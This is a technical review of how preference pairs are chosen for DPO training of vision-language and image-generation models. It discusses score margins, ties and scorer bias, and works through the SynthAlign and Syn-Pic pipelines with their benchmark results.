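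The table shows which pairs each rule keeps.

| Pair | Margin | Best against worst | All pairs | Minimum margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.3 | no | yes | no |
| A over C | 1.2 | no | yes | yes |
| A over D | 2.7 | yes | yes | yes |
| B over C | 0.9 | no | yes | no |
| B over D | 2.4 | no | yes | yes |
| C over D | 1.5 | no | yes | yes |

Best against worst keeps A over D, which mainly trains the policy to answer the question. Keeping all pairs gives six labels from four scores, but the labels depend on one another. D loses in three pairs, so if its score is wrong, up to three labels are wrong. The minimum margin removes A over B, whose scores are close. It also removes B over C, the only pair in which the two answers are identical except for the count.

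### Ties and minimum scores

Judge models usually grade in whole numbers, so ties are common. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese and English language model, gives a rule for handling them. A judge model grades four responses to each prompt from 1 to 10. If several share the top grade, the developers choose one at random as the winner, and if several share the bottom grade, they choose up to two as losers. They keep a pair only if the winner's grade is above 6 and the loser's is at least 2 points lower. They also drop pairs in which one final answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

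Filters like these also change the mix of prompts, because they keep only those on which the policy is inconsistent. In the training data for the smaller LLM-jp-4 model, one set of mathematics problems supplied 2,251 pairs when the model reasoned briefly and 478 when it reasoned at length. With longer reasoning, all four answers to a problem were probably correct more often, which left no 2-point gap between their scores.

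A reward model's scores almost never tie exactly, so a developer has to decide how close two scores must be to count as equal. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) describes normalising each scorer's outputs, dividing the range into 100 bins and treating two images in the same bin as tied. This is easy to apply, but two nearly identical scores still count as different if they fall on either side of a bin boundary. Treating scores as tied unless they differ by a minimum margin avoids this problem.

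Two responses can also tie on the dimension that matters and differ on another. Chen and colleagues had judge models compare responses on separate dimensions and told them to avoid ties. The judges still declared a tie in 17.4% of comparisons on counting objects, compared with 4.7% on describing a single object. A pair that ties on counting can still have a wide margin in overall score because one answer is better written.

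A winner can beat the loser by a wide margin and still be wrong, for example when all the candidates miscount the people at the bus stop. The *Improving Large Vision and Language Models* pipeline therefore keeps only winners with a score of at least 0.85. Like any fixed threshold, this is stricter on some prompts than on others. *OSPO* (2025) instead describes a filter for generated images that gives each image a score on every question in a list, and an overall score for how well it matches the prompt. The filter discards a pair if the winner's overall score is below 0.6 or if the loser passes every question, and it discards the prompt if no pair is left.

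### How selection affects random errors

A simple model shows why best against worst is so popular. Suppose each candidate's score is

score = quality + error

where quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half the variation in scores is then error.

For two candidates chosen at random, let q be the difference in their quality and e the difference in their errors. The scorer labels the pair correctly if q + e has the same sign as q, and wrongly if e has the opposite sign to q and is larger in size. If pairs are plotted with q on one axis and e on the other, they are equally likely to fall in any direction from the centre, because q and e are independent and vary equally. The wrongly labelled pairs fill two 45-degree wedges, or 90 degrees out of 360, so the scorer labels a random pair correctly 75% of the time.

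Now suppose the developer sees that the margin is m. Since quality and error contribute equally to the score, the best estimate of the quality difference is m/2, and the uncertainty around that estimate has a standard deviation of 1. So

P(correct label, given margin m) = Φ(m/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A margin of 0.5 gives a 60% chance of a correct label, a margin of 1 gives 69%, and a margin of 3 gives 93%. The highest and lowest of four scores are 2.9 apart on average, compared with 1.6 for two random candidates. Averaging the formula over all the margins that can occur gives 89% correct labels for best against worst of four. The figure is about 94% with six candidates and 97% with 10.

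This may explain why labels from weak and strong scorers gave such similar DPO results in Chen and colleagues' comparison. In the simple model, a weak scorer that orders only 65% of random pairs correctly would be right about 81% of the time when it picks the best and worst of six responses.

The formula also shows that only half of a large margin should be trusted, because the expected quality difference is m/2 and the rest is error. For best against worst of four, the average margin of 2.9 is 1.46 quality and 1.46 error. A candidate comes first partly because it is good and partly because the scorer overrated it. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) make the same point about text data in *Less is More*, noting that choosing pairs with large noisy margins favours those where the noise helped the winner. If the errors really are random, this does limited damage, because they follow no pattern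 in the responses that the policy could consistently learn.

### Why selection doesn't remove systematic errors

Suppose instead that the scorer's error comes from adding points for longer answers, and that length is unrelated to quality. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of four responses still labels 89% of pairs correctly. But quality and length now contribute equally to the score, so the longer response also wins 89% of the time, up from 75% in random pairs. On average, the winner is longer by 1.46 standard deviations, up from 0.8.

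In the extreme case where all four candidates are equally good, the scorer ranks them purely by length, so pairing the best-scored response with the worst-scored one pairs the longest with the shortest. More candidates or a higher minimum margin would widen this length gap. A developer who checked only the label error rate would see it fall from 25% to 11% and might miss that the winning responses had become longer relative to the losing ones.

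Pan and colleagues derive what DPO does with such a pattern. Let win(y) and lose(y) be the probabilities that response y appears as a winner or as a loser for a given prompt. If the two are drawn independently and training fully minimises the loss, the policy's new probability for y is proportional to

( win(y) / lose(y) )^(1/β) × ref(y)

The ratio doesn't depend on why a response wins. With β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so a response that appears twice as often among winners as among losers has its probability multiplied by 1,024 before rescaling. Real training stops well short of this limit but shifts probabilities in the same direction.

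Limiting the difference in the trait itself, as LLM-jp-4 does with length, protects more directly but works only for traits the developer has thought of. Requiring a second scorer to agree can catch others. Deng and colleagues found that pairs with the widest margin under one reward model could be ambiguous under another that performed about equally well on a benchmark. Combining margins from several sources removes many of these pairs, but not those that all the sources score wrongly in the same way.

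### Is the winner or the loser more important?

Pairing the best response with the worst gives both a better winner and a worse loser, so its success doesn't show which change helps. Pan and colleagues separated the two on text data. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy on different winner-loser pairs. Before DPO, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%. With the worst response always as the loser, the win rate after training was 25.8% when the winner was the second-worst response and 36.5% when it was the best. Keeping the best response as the winner but using the second-best as the loser lowered the win rate only to 33.6%.

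Pan and colleagues also varied the margin. Using better winning responses at roughly the same margin raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Wider margins appeared to add 3.0 to 4.6 points, but the winning responses in those datasets were also somewhat better. When the winning responses stayed the same and only the losing ones changed, the wider margin added 0.8 to 1.4 points. In another test, ordinary fine-tuning on the winning responses alone gave a win rate of 35.8%, close to the 37.6% from a form of DPO that kept generating new losing responses.

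This evidence suggests that generating more candidates helps mainly because the best one is better. However, the experiments used the same reward model to define quality throughout and contained no images. For hallucinations, the losing response could matter more, because the policy learns from it which false statements to avoid.

### Wide margins against narrow ones

Pairs with wide score margins have cleaner labels, and there is good evidence that training on pairs with very narrow margins helps little. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 text responses per prompt, scored them with ArmoRM, and paired responses from different points in the score distribution. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 34.63% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on pairs whose winner was two standard deviations above the mean and whose loser was one above it. The rate was 48.18%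 when the loser was instead two standard deviations below the mean. Deng and colleagues found that training on the 10% of a text dataset with the widest combined margins beat training on the whole dataset by 3 to 8 points.

However, Xiao and colleagues also found that the widest margin wasn't the best. As they raised the number of candidates from 5 to 200, pairing the best response with the worst stopped improving the policy and in some cases made it worse. The pairs may have become too easy. The worst of 200 responses is typically about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, and a policy can learn to avoid responses that bad without improving its ordinary answers. Of the six sets of pairs Xiao and colleagues tracked, these gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy, which they interpreted as a sign of overfitting. A systematic labelling error that grew with the number of candidates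 would produce much the same results. Random labelling errors can't explain them, since they become rarer as candidates are added.

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, studied how vision-language models overfit to easy pairs. Their main dataset had 180,000 pairs, with losing answers made by weakening the image or inserting errors. They estimated how easy each pair was from the gap between its two answers in CLIP similarity and in the probability a vision-language model gave them. Ordinary DPO quickly learned to separate the easy pairs and made much less progress on the hard ones. Ordinary DPO reduced the share of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's captions with hallucinated objects from 54.7% to 43.3% on one benchmark, but accuracy on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, fell from 62.0% to 45.3%.

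DA-DPO keeps all the pairs and multiplies β by a factor between 1 and 2, which is higher for easier pairs. An easy pair therefore has a larger gradient at first, but its gradient shrinks sooner as the policy learns to separate the two responses. If the original β times the difference in log-ratios is 2, a pair with a factor of 1 has a relative gradient weight of 0.12, and a pair with a factor of 2 has a weight of 0.04. With this change, the share of captions with hallucinated objects fell to 39.7% and GQA accuracy recovered to 59.8%.

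Deleting the easiest pairs was less effective. When Qiu and colleagues removed 10%, 25% or 50% of them, GQA accuracy rose to between 53.3% and 56.3%. But on SeedBench, a broader test of image understanding, the policy scored 50.3% to 52.2%, compared with 57.7% for ordinary DPO and 64.8% for DA-DPO. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deletion also removes useful variety.

They then split the pairs into quarters by margin and trained on each quarter separately. They conclude that training on the second-narrowest quarter reduces hallucination most, and that the narrowest quarter suffers from noise, such as correct answers labelled as losing. Their results only partly support this. With margins from the vision-language model, the second-narrowest quarter had the lowest rate of hallucinated objects, at 42.3%. With margins from CLIP, the narrowest quarter had the lowest rate, at 41.3%, and the widest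 had the highest, at 52.7%.

A plausible wrong answer is probably more useful as the losing response than an absurd one, as long as it is clearly wrong. In *S2H-DPO*, Shukla, Jandial and Ross (2026) apply this idea to questions about several images, without a reward model. For one type of question, the losing answer is a reasonable description of all the images, although the prompt asked about only one. They discard the quarter of pairs in which the two answers are most similar, since the losing answer may be correct by accident.

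Developers can also use both kinds of pair in sequence. *Curriculum-DPO++* ranks the images for each prompt by score and trains first on pairs far apart in the ranking, then on closer ones. It leaves out the most ambiguous pairs to avoid fitting the reward model's biases. Distance in rank can be misleading, because neighbouring images may have very different scores and distant ones may have almost the same score.

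The scorer's margin also doesn't show what the policy has already learned. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the policy's implicit margin, which is β times the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. The two margins often identify different pairs as valuable. Huang and colleagues favour pairs that the scorer separates widely but the policy does not yet separate. Deng and colleagues prefer pairs on which both margins are wide, and take the implicit margin from a small model trained beforehand. Both teams report gains on text, so the best use of the implicit margin remains unsettled.

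Xiao and colleagues offer a rule that uses only the scores. The winner is the highest-scoring of all the candidates, and the loser is the lowest-scoring of five chosen at random. Adding candidates improves the winner without making the loser worse. In their tests with this rule, the policy improved as the number of candidates grew, up to a point.

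## A worked case with answers about images: SynthAlign

The vase example comes from the pipeline in *Multimodal Preference Data Synthetic Alignment with Reward Model* (Wijaya, Nguyen and Cheung, 2024). The pipeline was called PDS-DPO when the paper was first posted in December 2024, and a later revision renamed it SynthAlign. Two reward models do all the selecting, one for images and one for answers. The model that scores answers never receives the image.

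### From a scene description to a labelled pair

GPT-4 first writes short scene descriptions on ten topics, such as art, cooking, transport and weather. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a text-to-image model, then makes four images from each description, at guidance scales of 5, 7, 9 and 11. The guidance scale controls how strongly the model pushes an image towards its prompt. ImageReward scores the four images, and Wijaya and colleagues keep the one with the highest score. For an elderly couple feeding ducks, the image at scale 7 scored 2.23, while the image at scale 9, in which the couple seem to be standing in the water, scored −0.18. Other choices were much closer, such as between two images of a metro train crossing a bridge, which scored 2.08 and 2.15.

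GPT-4 then writes a question about the chosen image, taking the details from the scene description. Four open vision-language models each answer the question with the image as input. In the first version of the paper, all four were variants of LLaVA-1.6. ArmoRM scores the answers. The highest-scoring answer becomes the winning response, and the lowest-scoring answer becomes the losing response.

This rule has no minimum margin, so a question produces a pair even when all four answers are about equally good. A developer adding a minimum would have to set it on ArmoRM's own scale, where the gaps between scores are very small. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for inspecting reward models, reports typical gaps between paired responses of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM and 4 to 10 for Skywork-Reward, another text-only scorer.

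Finally, Wijaya and colleagues train LLaVA-1.5-7B on the pairs with DPO for two epochs, keeping the part that processes images frozen. Their main dataset has about 9,000 pairs, and they also try datasets of 2,000 to 12,000 pairs.

### What ArmoRM scores

ArmoRM's own paper confirms that it works on text alone. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, join the text of the prompt to the text of the response, and the model rates the result on its 19 attributes. The final score is

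score = the sum over 19 attributes of weight × (rating − λ × verbosity rating)

The weights depend only on the prompt, so they are the same for all four answers to a question. Wang and colleagues set λ separately for each attribute so that the adjusted ratings don't correlate with verbosity on a reference dataset. No term in the formula depends on an image. If someone replaced the picture of the vase with one of a red teapot, the two answers about blue-green glaze would keep the same scores and the same label.

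In the metro pair, the question is about the views passengers might enjoy as the train crosses a river with skyscrapers in the distance. The losing response lists things they might see, including parks, boats and street scenes, and Wijaya and colleagues attribute the loss to speculative language. ArmoRM can respond to phrases such as "may be present", but it can't check whether the picture contains boats, so its score can't distinguish a correct mention of them from a hallucinated one.

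Wijaya and colleagues say they use reward models partly because GPT-4 is expensive and hallucinates. But ArmoRM still relies partly on GPT-4's ratings, which make up UltraFeedback, the largest of its eight rating datasets.

### Why the labels may still be useful

The question gives ArmoRM a good deal of information about the picture. GPT-4 takes the question's details from the description used to generate the image, so the question about the vase mentions the flowing lines and the blue-green glaze. An answer about a plain white vase would contradict the question, and a text-only scorer could penalise it. This works only if the image matches its description. If Stable Diffusion had made the glaze brown, ArmoRM would probably score an answer that accepted the false premise higher than one that corrected it. The choice of image using ImageReward therefore also affects the quality of the answer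 labels.

Wording can also be a clue to accuracy. Sun and colleagues observed that longer answers from vision-language models tend to contain more hallucinations, so a scorer that penalises padding and guesswork may remove some false statements without identifying them as false. The four answering models also differ in ability, and if the one that writes best makes the fewest visual mistakes, ArmoRM can pick the more accurate answer because it is better written.

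Many of the questions can be answered almost without the image, such as why families light oil lamps at Diwali or how a shipyard builds a cargo ship. A text-only scorer is reasonably well suited to judging answers to these. Other questions, such as what equations a professor is writing on the board, depend entirely on the image.

The additional pairs that Wijaya and colleagues print are less reassuring. In a pair about recycling aluminium cans, the losing response begins by saying that the image shows a pile of crushed cans. The winning response never mentions the image and describes recycling in six steps, using more than twice as many words. In another pair, about robots welding car frames, only the losing response refers to the image. A third winning response, about prints of butterflies, lists the number of wings among the differences between species, although butterflies have four. The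 text alone is enough to catch that error. These are only a few examples, but a model trained with DPO on pairs like the first two could learn to favour general knowledge over describing the image.

### What changed after training on 9,000 pairs

The table compares LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after training, using the figures that Wijaya and colleagues report. All are percentages.

| Measure | What it counts | Before | After |
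|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | answers in which a judge model finds a hallucination | 51.0 | 25.0 |
| POPE accuracy | correct yes-or-no answers about whether an object is in the image | 86.1 | 87.6 |
| POPE precision | "yes" answers that are correct | 89.1 | 97.8 |
| Object HalBench, sentence level | captions that mention an absent object | 66.8 | 40.7 |
| Object HalBench, object level | mentioned objects that are absent | 12.7 | 24.8 |
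| AMBER CHAIR | mentioned objects that are absent | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| AMBER coverage | objects in the image that the caption mentions | 51.6 | 49.7 |

CHAIR measures, which include Object HalBench's two rates, compare the objects in a caption with those in the image. *RLHF-V* (2023) defines the sentence-level rate as the share of captions that mention an object that isn't in the image, leaving out captions that mention none of the objects in COCO, a dataset of labelled photographs. The object-level rate divides false mentions by all mentions of COCO objects.

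The largest improvement is on MMHal-Bench, which Sun and colleagues built from 96 open questions about images. A judge model, here GPT-4V, compares each answer with a human answer and a list of objects in the image. The number of answers with hallucinations fell from 49 to 24, too large a drop to be chance. The average quality score rose from 2.36 to 3.49, the same score Wijaya and colleagues list for GPT-4V. That is surprisingly high for a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4V may reward some of the same writing habits as ArmoRM. On AMBER, which checks captions without a judge model, the share of false objects barely changed.

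The model's answers on POPE changed more than its accuracy suggests. The test asks about present and absent objects equally often, so accuracy and precision determine the other rates. The share of absent objects that the model wrongly reported as present fell from about 10% to 2%, but the share of present objects that it recognised also fell, from about 82% to 77%. The model answered "yes" less often, which helps on a test of hallucination but would be a drawback for a user who wants to know what is in a picture. The small drop in AMBER coverage is consistent with this change.

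Among the broader tests, the policy's score rose from 50.0 to 55.3 on VizWiz and from 31.1 to 34.1 on MM-Vet, but by only 0.2 each on MMMU and SEED.

### The conflicting Object HalBench results

The sentence-level rate can fall while the object-level rate rises. Suppose ten captions mention ten objects each, and seven of the captions contain a total of 13 false objects. The sentence-level rate is 70% and the object-level rate is 13%. If the trained model mentions only three objects per caption, and four captions contain a total of seven false objects, the sentence-level rate drops to 40% and the object-level rate rises to 23%. But captions with so few objects should have reduced AMBER coverage by far more than two points.

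A mismatch between test set-ups is the more likely explanation. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the same three figures for LLaVA-1.5: 66.8 and 12.7 on the CHAIR measures and 85.90% on POPE. Wijaya and colleagues use 85.90% as the POPE baseline in the same table as their Object HalBench results, so they probably took the whole row from the earlier paper.

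Other teams have measured different baselines. Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, report a sentence-level rate of 51.3% and an object-level rate of 25.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) reports 54.7% and 26.5% for LLaVA-1.5. Against Nam and Jeong's baseline, SynthAlign would have lowered the sentence-level rate by 10.6 points instead of 26.1, and lowered the object-level rate by 1.1 points instead of raising it by 12.1.

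Published results for POVID vary just as much. Zhou and colleagues, who introduced the method, report 31.8% and 5.4%, Nam and Jeong 31.6% and 16.3%, and Wijaya and colleagues 50.7% and 15.3%. *mDPO* (2024) lists 48.1% and 24.4%, with a warning that the figures aren't directly comparable with its own. A ranking on this benchmark assembled from several papers means little.

SynthAlign's own runs at different dataset sizes are a better guide. As the dataset grew from 2,000 to 12,000 pairs, the sentence-level rate fell steadily from 47.3% to 39.0% and the object-level rate from 35.9% to 23.6%. POPE accuracy rose from 82.1% to 88.1%. The accuracy with 2,000 pairs was below the baseline, so the smallest dataset may have done some harm.

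The results for LLaVA-1.6-7B, a stronger policy, are weaker. With 9,000 pairs, its sentence-level hallucination rate rose from 11.7% to 14.0% and its object-level rate from 6.8% to 8.5%, while its POPE accuracy fell from 86.5% to 84.9%. With 12,000 pairs, the hallucination rates were 10.0% and 5.9% and POPE accuracy was 86.6%, all slightly better than before training. If the test used 300 captions, the three sentence-level rates would correspond to 35, 42 and 30 captions with a false object, and differences of that size could be chance. LLaVA-1.6 would also plausibly gain less if related models wrote the answers.

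### How well does ImageReward choose the image?

Wijaya and colleagues describe a significant overlap between ImageReward's choices and those of CLIP and BLIP, another model that matches images with text. ImageReward chose the same top image as CLIP for 36.8% of prompts and the same top image as BLIP for 31.8%. With four images per prompt, two scorers choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. The CLIP figure is what one would see if the two scorers agreed on about one prompt in six and chose independently on the rest. The overlap between ImageReward's and CLIP's top two images was 59.5%, where chance gives 50%, and for the top three it was 79.1%, where chance gives 75%.

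Weak agreement with CLIP doesn't make ImageReward a poor scorer, because a scorer better than CLIP has to disagree with it sometimes. Wijaya and colleagues use ImageReward because they expect it to be better. To test this, they asked GPT-4o to choose between the two scorers' picks in 100 comparisons. GPT-4o preferred ImageReward's image 53 times and CLIP's 37 times, with 10 ties.

ImageReward won 59% of the untied comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 69%. In a sign test, which drops the ties, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time if ImageReward and CLIP were equally likely to win each comparison. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the result doesn't clearly separate the two. GPT-4o's preference is also only a proxy for a human one.

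The selection rule always keeps the image that ImageReward scores highest, even if all four are bad. Wijaya and colleagues show discarded images with missing legs, merged fingers and a third hand, but a prompt that produced four such images would still add one to the dataset. Their training runs vary the number of pairs and the policy, and none uses randomly chosen images, so the selection rule's effect on the trained model is unknown.

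### Does SynthAlign beat human labels?

SynthAlign's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench is 25.0%, much lower than the 51.0% that Wijaya and colleagues list for RLHF-V, which used 1,400 examples with human corrections. It is also lower than the 62.5% for LLaVA-RLHF, which used 122,000 examples and human feedback. The gap doesn't show that reward-model labels are better than human ones, because these datasets differ in almost everything else. SynthAlign uses generated images and answers from several models. LLaVA-RLHF is also a different policy, which Sun and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning instead of DPO.

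The same problem affects comparisons among AI-labelled datasets. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) lists GPT-4V as the judge for both VLFeedback and POVID, but the two datasets pair answers differently. VLFeedback compares answers from different models. In POVID's 17,000 examples, the preferred answer is an existing reference answer and the rejected one is a corrupted copy of it. If one dataset worked better, it would be hard to say why, even though the judge is the same.

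A fair test would keep SynthAlign's images, questions and answers and change only the labels. One copy of the data could be labelled by human annotators, one by a scorer that takes the image as input, and one at random. SynthAlign's training runs don't include this comparison. The random labels matter because in the caption experiment by Li and colleagues described earlier, randomly chosen winners produced about 60% of the improvement that a scorer's labels did. Without a random-label control, nobody can tell how much of SynthAlign's gain came from ArmoRM and how much from further training on fluent answers by newer models.

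### What later pipelines changed

The most obvious fix is to give the scorer the image, as Chen and colleagues did when they labelled a policy's own answers with VL-MDR. This idea is older than SynthAlign. In *RLAIF-V* (2024), an open vision-language model does the labelling. *MiniCPM-V* (2024) describes the method as splitting each answer into claims, turning each claim into a yes-or-no question, and having the labelling model score it against the image. All the candidates come from the policy, so that differences in style between models don't affect the labels. Wijaya and colleagues list AMBER CHAIR at 3.0% for RLAIF-V and 7.5% for SynthAlign, with nearly the same coverage. But image-based labels can have drawbacks too. In Nam and Jeong's tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on CV-Bench, a test of visual understanding, fell from 61.9 before alignment to 42.4 after RLAIF-V.

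Some teams give the scoring model more information or add a human check. *Anyprefer* (2025) describes a judge model that scores answers with the help of external tools, and reports an average gain of 3.66% across nine vision-language datasets. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes reward models that propose a ranking of candidates before human annotators decide. For its automatically labelled data, the Seed team uses questions with known answers. It avoids inserting errors to create losing responses, because a reward model can learn to recognise the edits.

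An easier repair for SynthAlign might be to give ArmoRM the description that Stable Diffusion used to generate each image. Sun and colleagues similarly gave their reward model human-written captions of the image, alongside the question and answer, to help it catch claims that the captions don't support. The descriptions would help only as far as the images match them, and ArmoRM's training didn't prepare it to check answers against captions.

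ViPSy, Nam and Jeong's pipeline from June 2026, makes the most thorough changes. The policy first writes several captions of a real image, and a text-to-image model draws a new picture from each. A judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares each new picture with the original and lists the objects they share. Given the original image and the combined list, the policy writes eight candidate descriptions. The judge then checks them against the original image and picks the best-grounded as the winner and the worst-grounded as the loser. DPO trains on this pair with only the original image and prompt as input, so the trained model doesn't need the list.

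With these pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B's sentence-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 51.3% to 4.0%, and its AMBER CHAIR fell from 7.9% to 1.8%. Nam and Jeong's main results don't report coverage, so some of this drop may come from the model mentioning fewer objects. Their average of five hallucination measures from the two benchmarks fell from 25.2 to 7.1 without the list of objects and to 3.7 with it. Most of the improvement therefore came from sampling the policy's own answers and judging them against the image.

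Replacing the policy's candidates with answers from larger models made the average much worse, at 11.2 to 16.0 depending on the model. SynthAlign may have the same problem, because its answers also come from other models.

Nam and Jeong also ran part of the relabelling test that SynthAlign lacks. Two other judges, Qwen3-VL-30B and GPT-5 mini, agreed with the original choices 98.4% and 95.8% of the time, and training on their labels gave similar results. All three judges take the image as input, though, so the experiment doesn't measure what a text-only scorer would lose. It also doesn't rule out mistakes that all three share.

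Much of the apparent success of both pipelines comes from starting with a weak model, LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023 and hallucinates often. When Nam and Jeong applied ViPSy to the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average of the five hallucination measures fell only from 9.5 to 8.2.

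## A worked case with generated images: Syn-Pic

SynthAlign uses a single reward model, ArmoRM, to make each choice, so ArmoRM's errors go directly into the labels. Karthik and colleagues combined five scorers to label Syn-Pic, a dataset of generated images from October 2024. They also trained a model on randomly chosen labels as a control, which SynthAlign did not do.

### From prompts to ranked images

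Karthik and colleagues took 58,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic v2, a later release of the dataset described earlier. They generated one image per prompt with each of four text-to-image models (SDXL, SD3-Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade), 232,000 images in all. Four of the five scorers, PickScore, HPSv2.1, ImageReward and MPS, were trained on human preferences. The fifth, VQAScore, is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes.

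For each scorer, Syn-Pic gives an image one point for every other image it outscores. If it averaged the raw scores instead, the scorer with the widest range would dominate the average. In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues tested nine image models, whose average scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.94 on ImageReward but only from 0.262 to 0.271 on HPSv2.

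Suppose the prompt is "three green apples beside a blue cup". Image A is beautifully lit but shows four apples, and image C is a dull picture with exactly three. The points might look like this:

| Scorer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| MPS | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| PickScore | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ImageReward | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| VQAScore | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total out of 15 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
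| Share of comparisons won | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Each image is compared with three others under five scorers, which makes 15 comparisons. Image A wins 12 of them, a win rate of 0.8, and ranks first. A win by a small score margin counts as much as a win by a large one. The other scorers can also outvote the only one that is right, as happens here to VQAScore on the number of apples.

### How RankDPO weights the pairs

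Ordinary DPO would treat the six possible pairs from these images alike. Karthik and colleagues propose RankDPO, which multiplies each pair's loss by a weight. The weight depends on the share of comparisons that each image won and on its rank, with 1 as the best:

gain = 2^share − 1

weight = (difference in gain) × (difference in 1 / log(1 + rank))

Both differences count as positive. A's gain is 2^0.8 − 1 = 0.74, and the gains of B, C and D are 0.52, 0.32 and 0.15. With logarithms to base 2, the rank terms are 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43. (Another base would scale all the weights equally.)

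| Pair | Difference in gain | Difference in rank term | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.083 |
| A over C | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.211 |
| A over D | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.337 |
| B over C | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.026 |
| B over D | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.073 |
| C over D | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.012 |

The pair A over D has about 28 times the weight of C over D. The three pairs that include A carry 85% of the total weight, so RankDPO depends heavily on the scorers ranking the right image first. In the apple example, most of the training signal would push the policy towards the picture with the wrong number of apples.

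### What the labels cost

Karthik and colleagues estimate that human labels for Pick-a-Pic v2 cost nearly $50,000, at five cents for each of its 959,000 comparisons. Syn-Pic cost roughly $200, of which $185.60 went on generating images and less than $20 on running the five scorers.

These totals aren't directly comparable because the human figure leaves out image generation and Pick-a-Pic v2 has more comparisons than Syn-Pic. Syn-Pic's 58,000 prompts yield 348,000 pairs, which would cost $17,400 to label at five cents each. For labelling alone, the scorers are therefore at least 870 times cheaper. Using GPT-4o as a judge would cost over $450 just to process the images.

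The $20 also leaves out the cost of the human choices that trained the scorers.

### How much of the improvement comes from the labels?

RankDPO raised SDXL's score from 0.55 to 0.61 on GenEval, which mostly uses an object detector to check images against short prompts. Karthik and colleagues ran their more detailed comparisons on DPG-Bench, whose prompts average 67 words. They scored the images with DSG, which turns the prompt into questions that a model answers from the image; VQAScore, described above; and Q-Align, which rates visual quality from 0 to 1.

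| Training of SDXL | DSG | VQAScore | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.65 | 84.33 | 0.72 |
| DPO, random labels | 75.66 | 84.42 | 0.74 |
| DPO, HPSv2.1 labels | 78.04 | 86.22 | 0.83 |
| DPO, labels from five scorers | 78.84 | 86.27 | 0.81 |
| DPO, five scorers, weighted by gain | 79.15 | 87.43 | 0.82 |
| RankDPO | 79.26 | 87.52 | 0.81 |
| RankDPO, images from SDXL only | 78.40 | 86.76 | 0.74 |
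| Ordinary fine-tuning on winning images | 76.56 | 85.45 | 0.78 |
| DPO, human labels and images from Pick-a-Pic v2 | 76.74 | 85.67 | 0.74 |

With random labels, DPO achieved about a quarter of the DSG gain it achieved with labels from five scorers. The other three-quarters depended on which image the scorers marked as better. That share is larger than in the caption experiment by Li and colleagues, so labels seem to have mattered more here.

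Most of that benefit came from the first scorer, HPSv2.1. Used alone, it achieved 81% of the DSG gain from five scorers, almost all of the VQAScore gain, and a slightly higher visual quality score. The five-scorer labels added 0.8 points on DSG, but Karthik and colleagues report no error bars for these tests, so the advantage of voting could be smaller than it looks.

RankDPO's advantage over DPO comes mainly from weighting by gain. This weighting alone raised DSG from 78.84 to 79.15, and adding the rank term raised it only to 79.26. The useful information seems to be how much higher one image scored than another.

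The source of the images made a large difference to visual quality. When Karthik and colleagues used only SDXL's own images, varying the random seed, RankDPO kept 81% of its DSG gain but raised Q-Align only from 0.72 to 0.74. Apparently, training on the best of its own images was enough to make SDXL follow prompts better, but it needed images from other models to produce better-looking ones. The image source also complicates comparisons with the human-label row, because Pick-a-Pic v2 has different, mostly older images. Karthik and colleagues take its lower scores as a sign that image quality matters.

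The gains were smaller for SD3-Medium, which had already gone through DPO on three million human preferences. Its DSG score rose from 85.54 to 86.78 and its visual quality from 0.67 to 0.68. It was probably one of the stronger models in the set and had less to learn from the others.

In a user study on 450 DPG-Bench prompts, people chose the better image overall, and they preferred RankDPO's images to those from plain SDXL and from SDXL trained with DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2. The study supports the method as a whole, but it didn't compare five scorers with one, so the evidence for voting comes from automatic measures.

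### Relabelling the same images

A cleaner test keeps the human-labelled images and replaces only the labels. Automatic labels for image models date back at least to 2023, when Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO in a paper that Karthik and colleagues list among the preliminary explorations of the idea. Zhao and colleagues have since run a test of this kind, training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 100,000 rows of Pick-a-Pic v2, once with the human labels and once with ImageReward labels, and scoring the results on 500 prompts.

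| Training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.33 | 0.173 | 5.949 | 0.2622 |
| DPO, human labels | 20.66 | 0.278 | 6.044 | 0.2650 |
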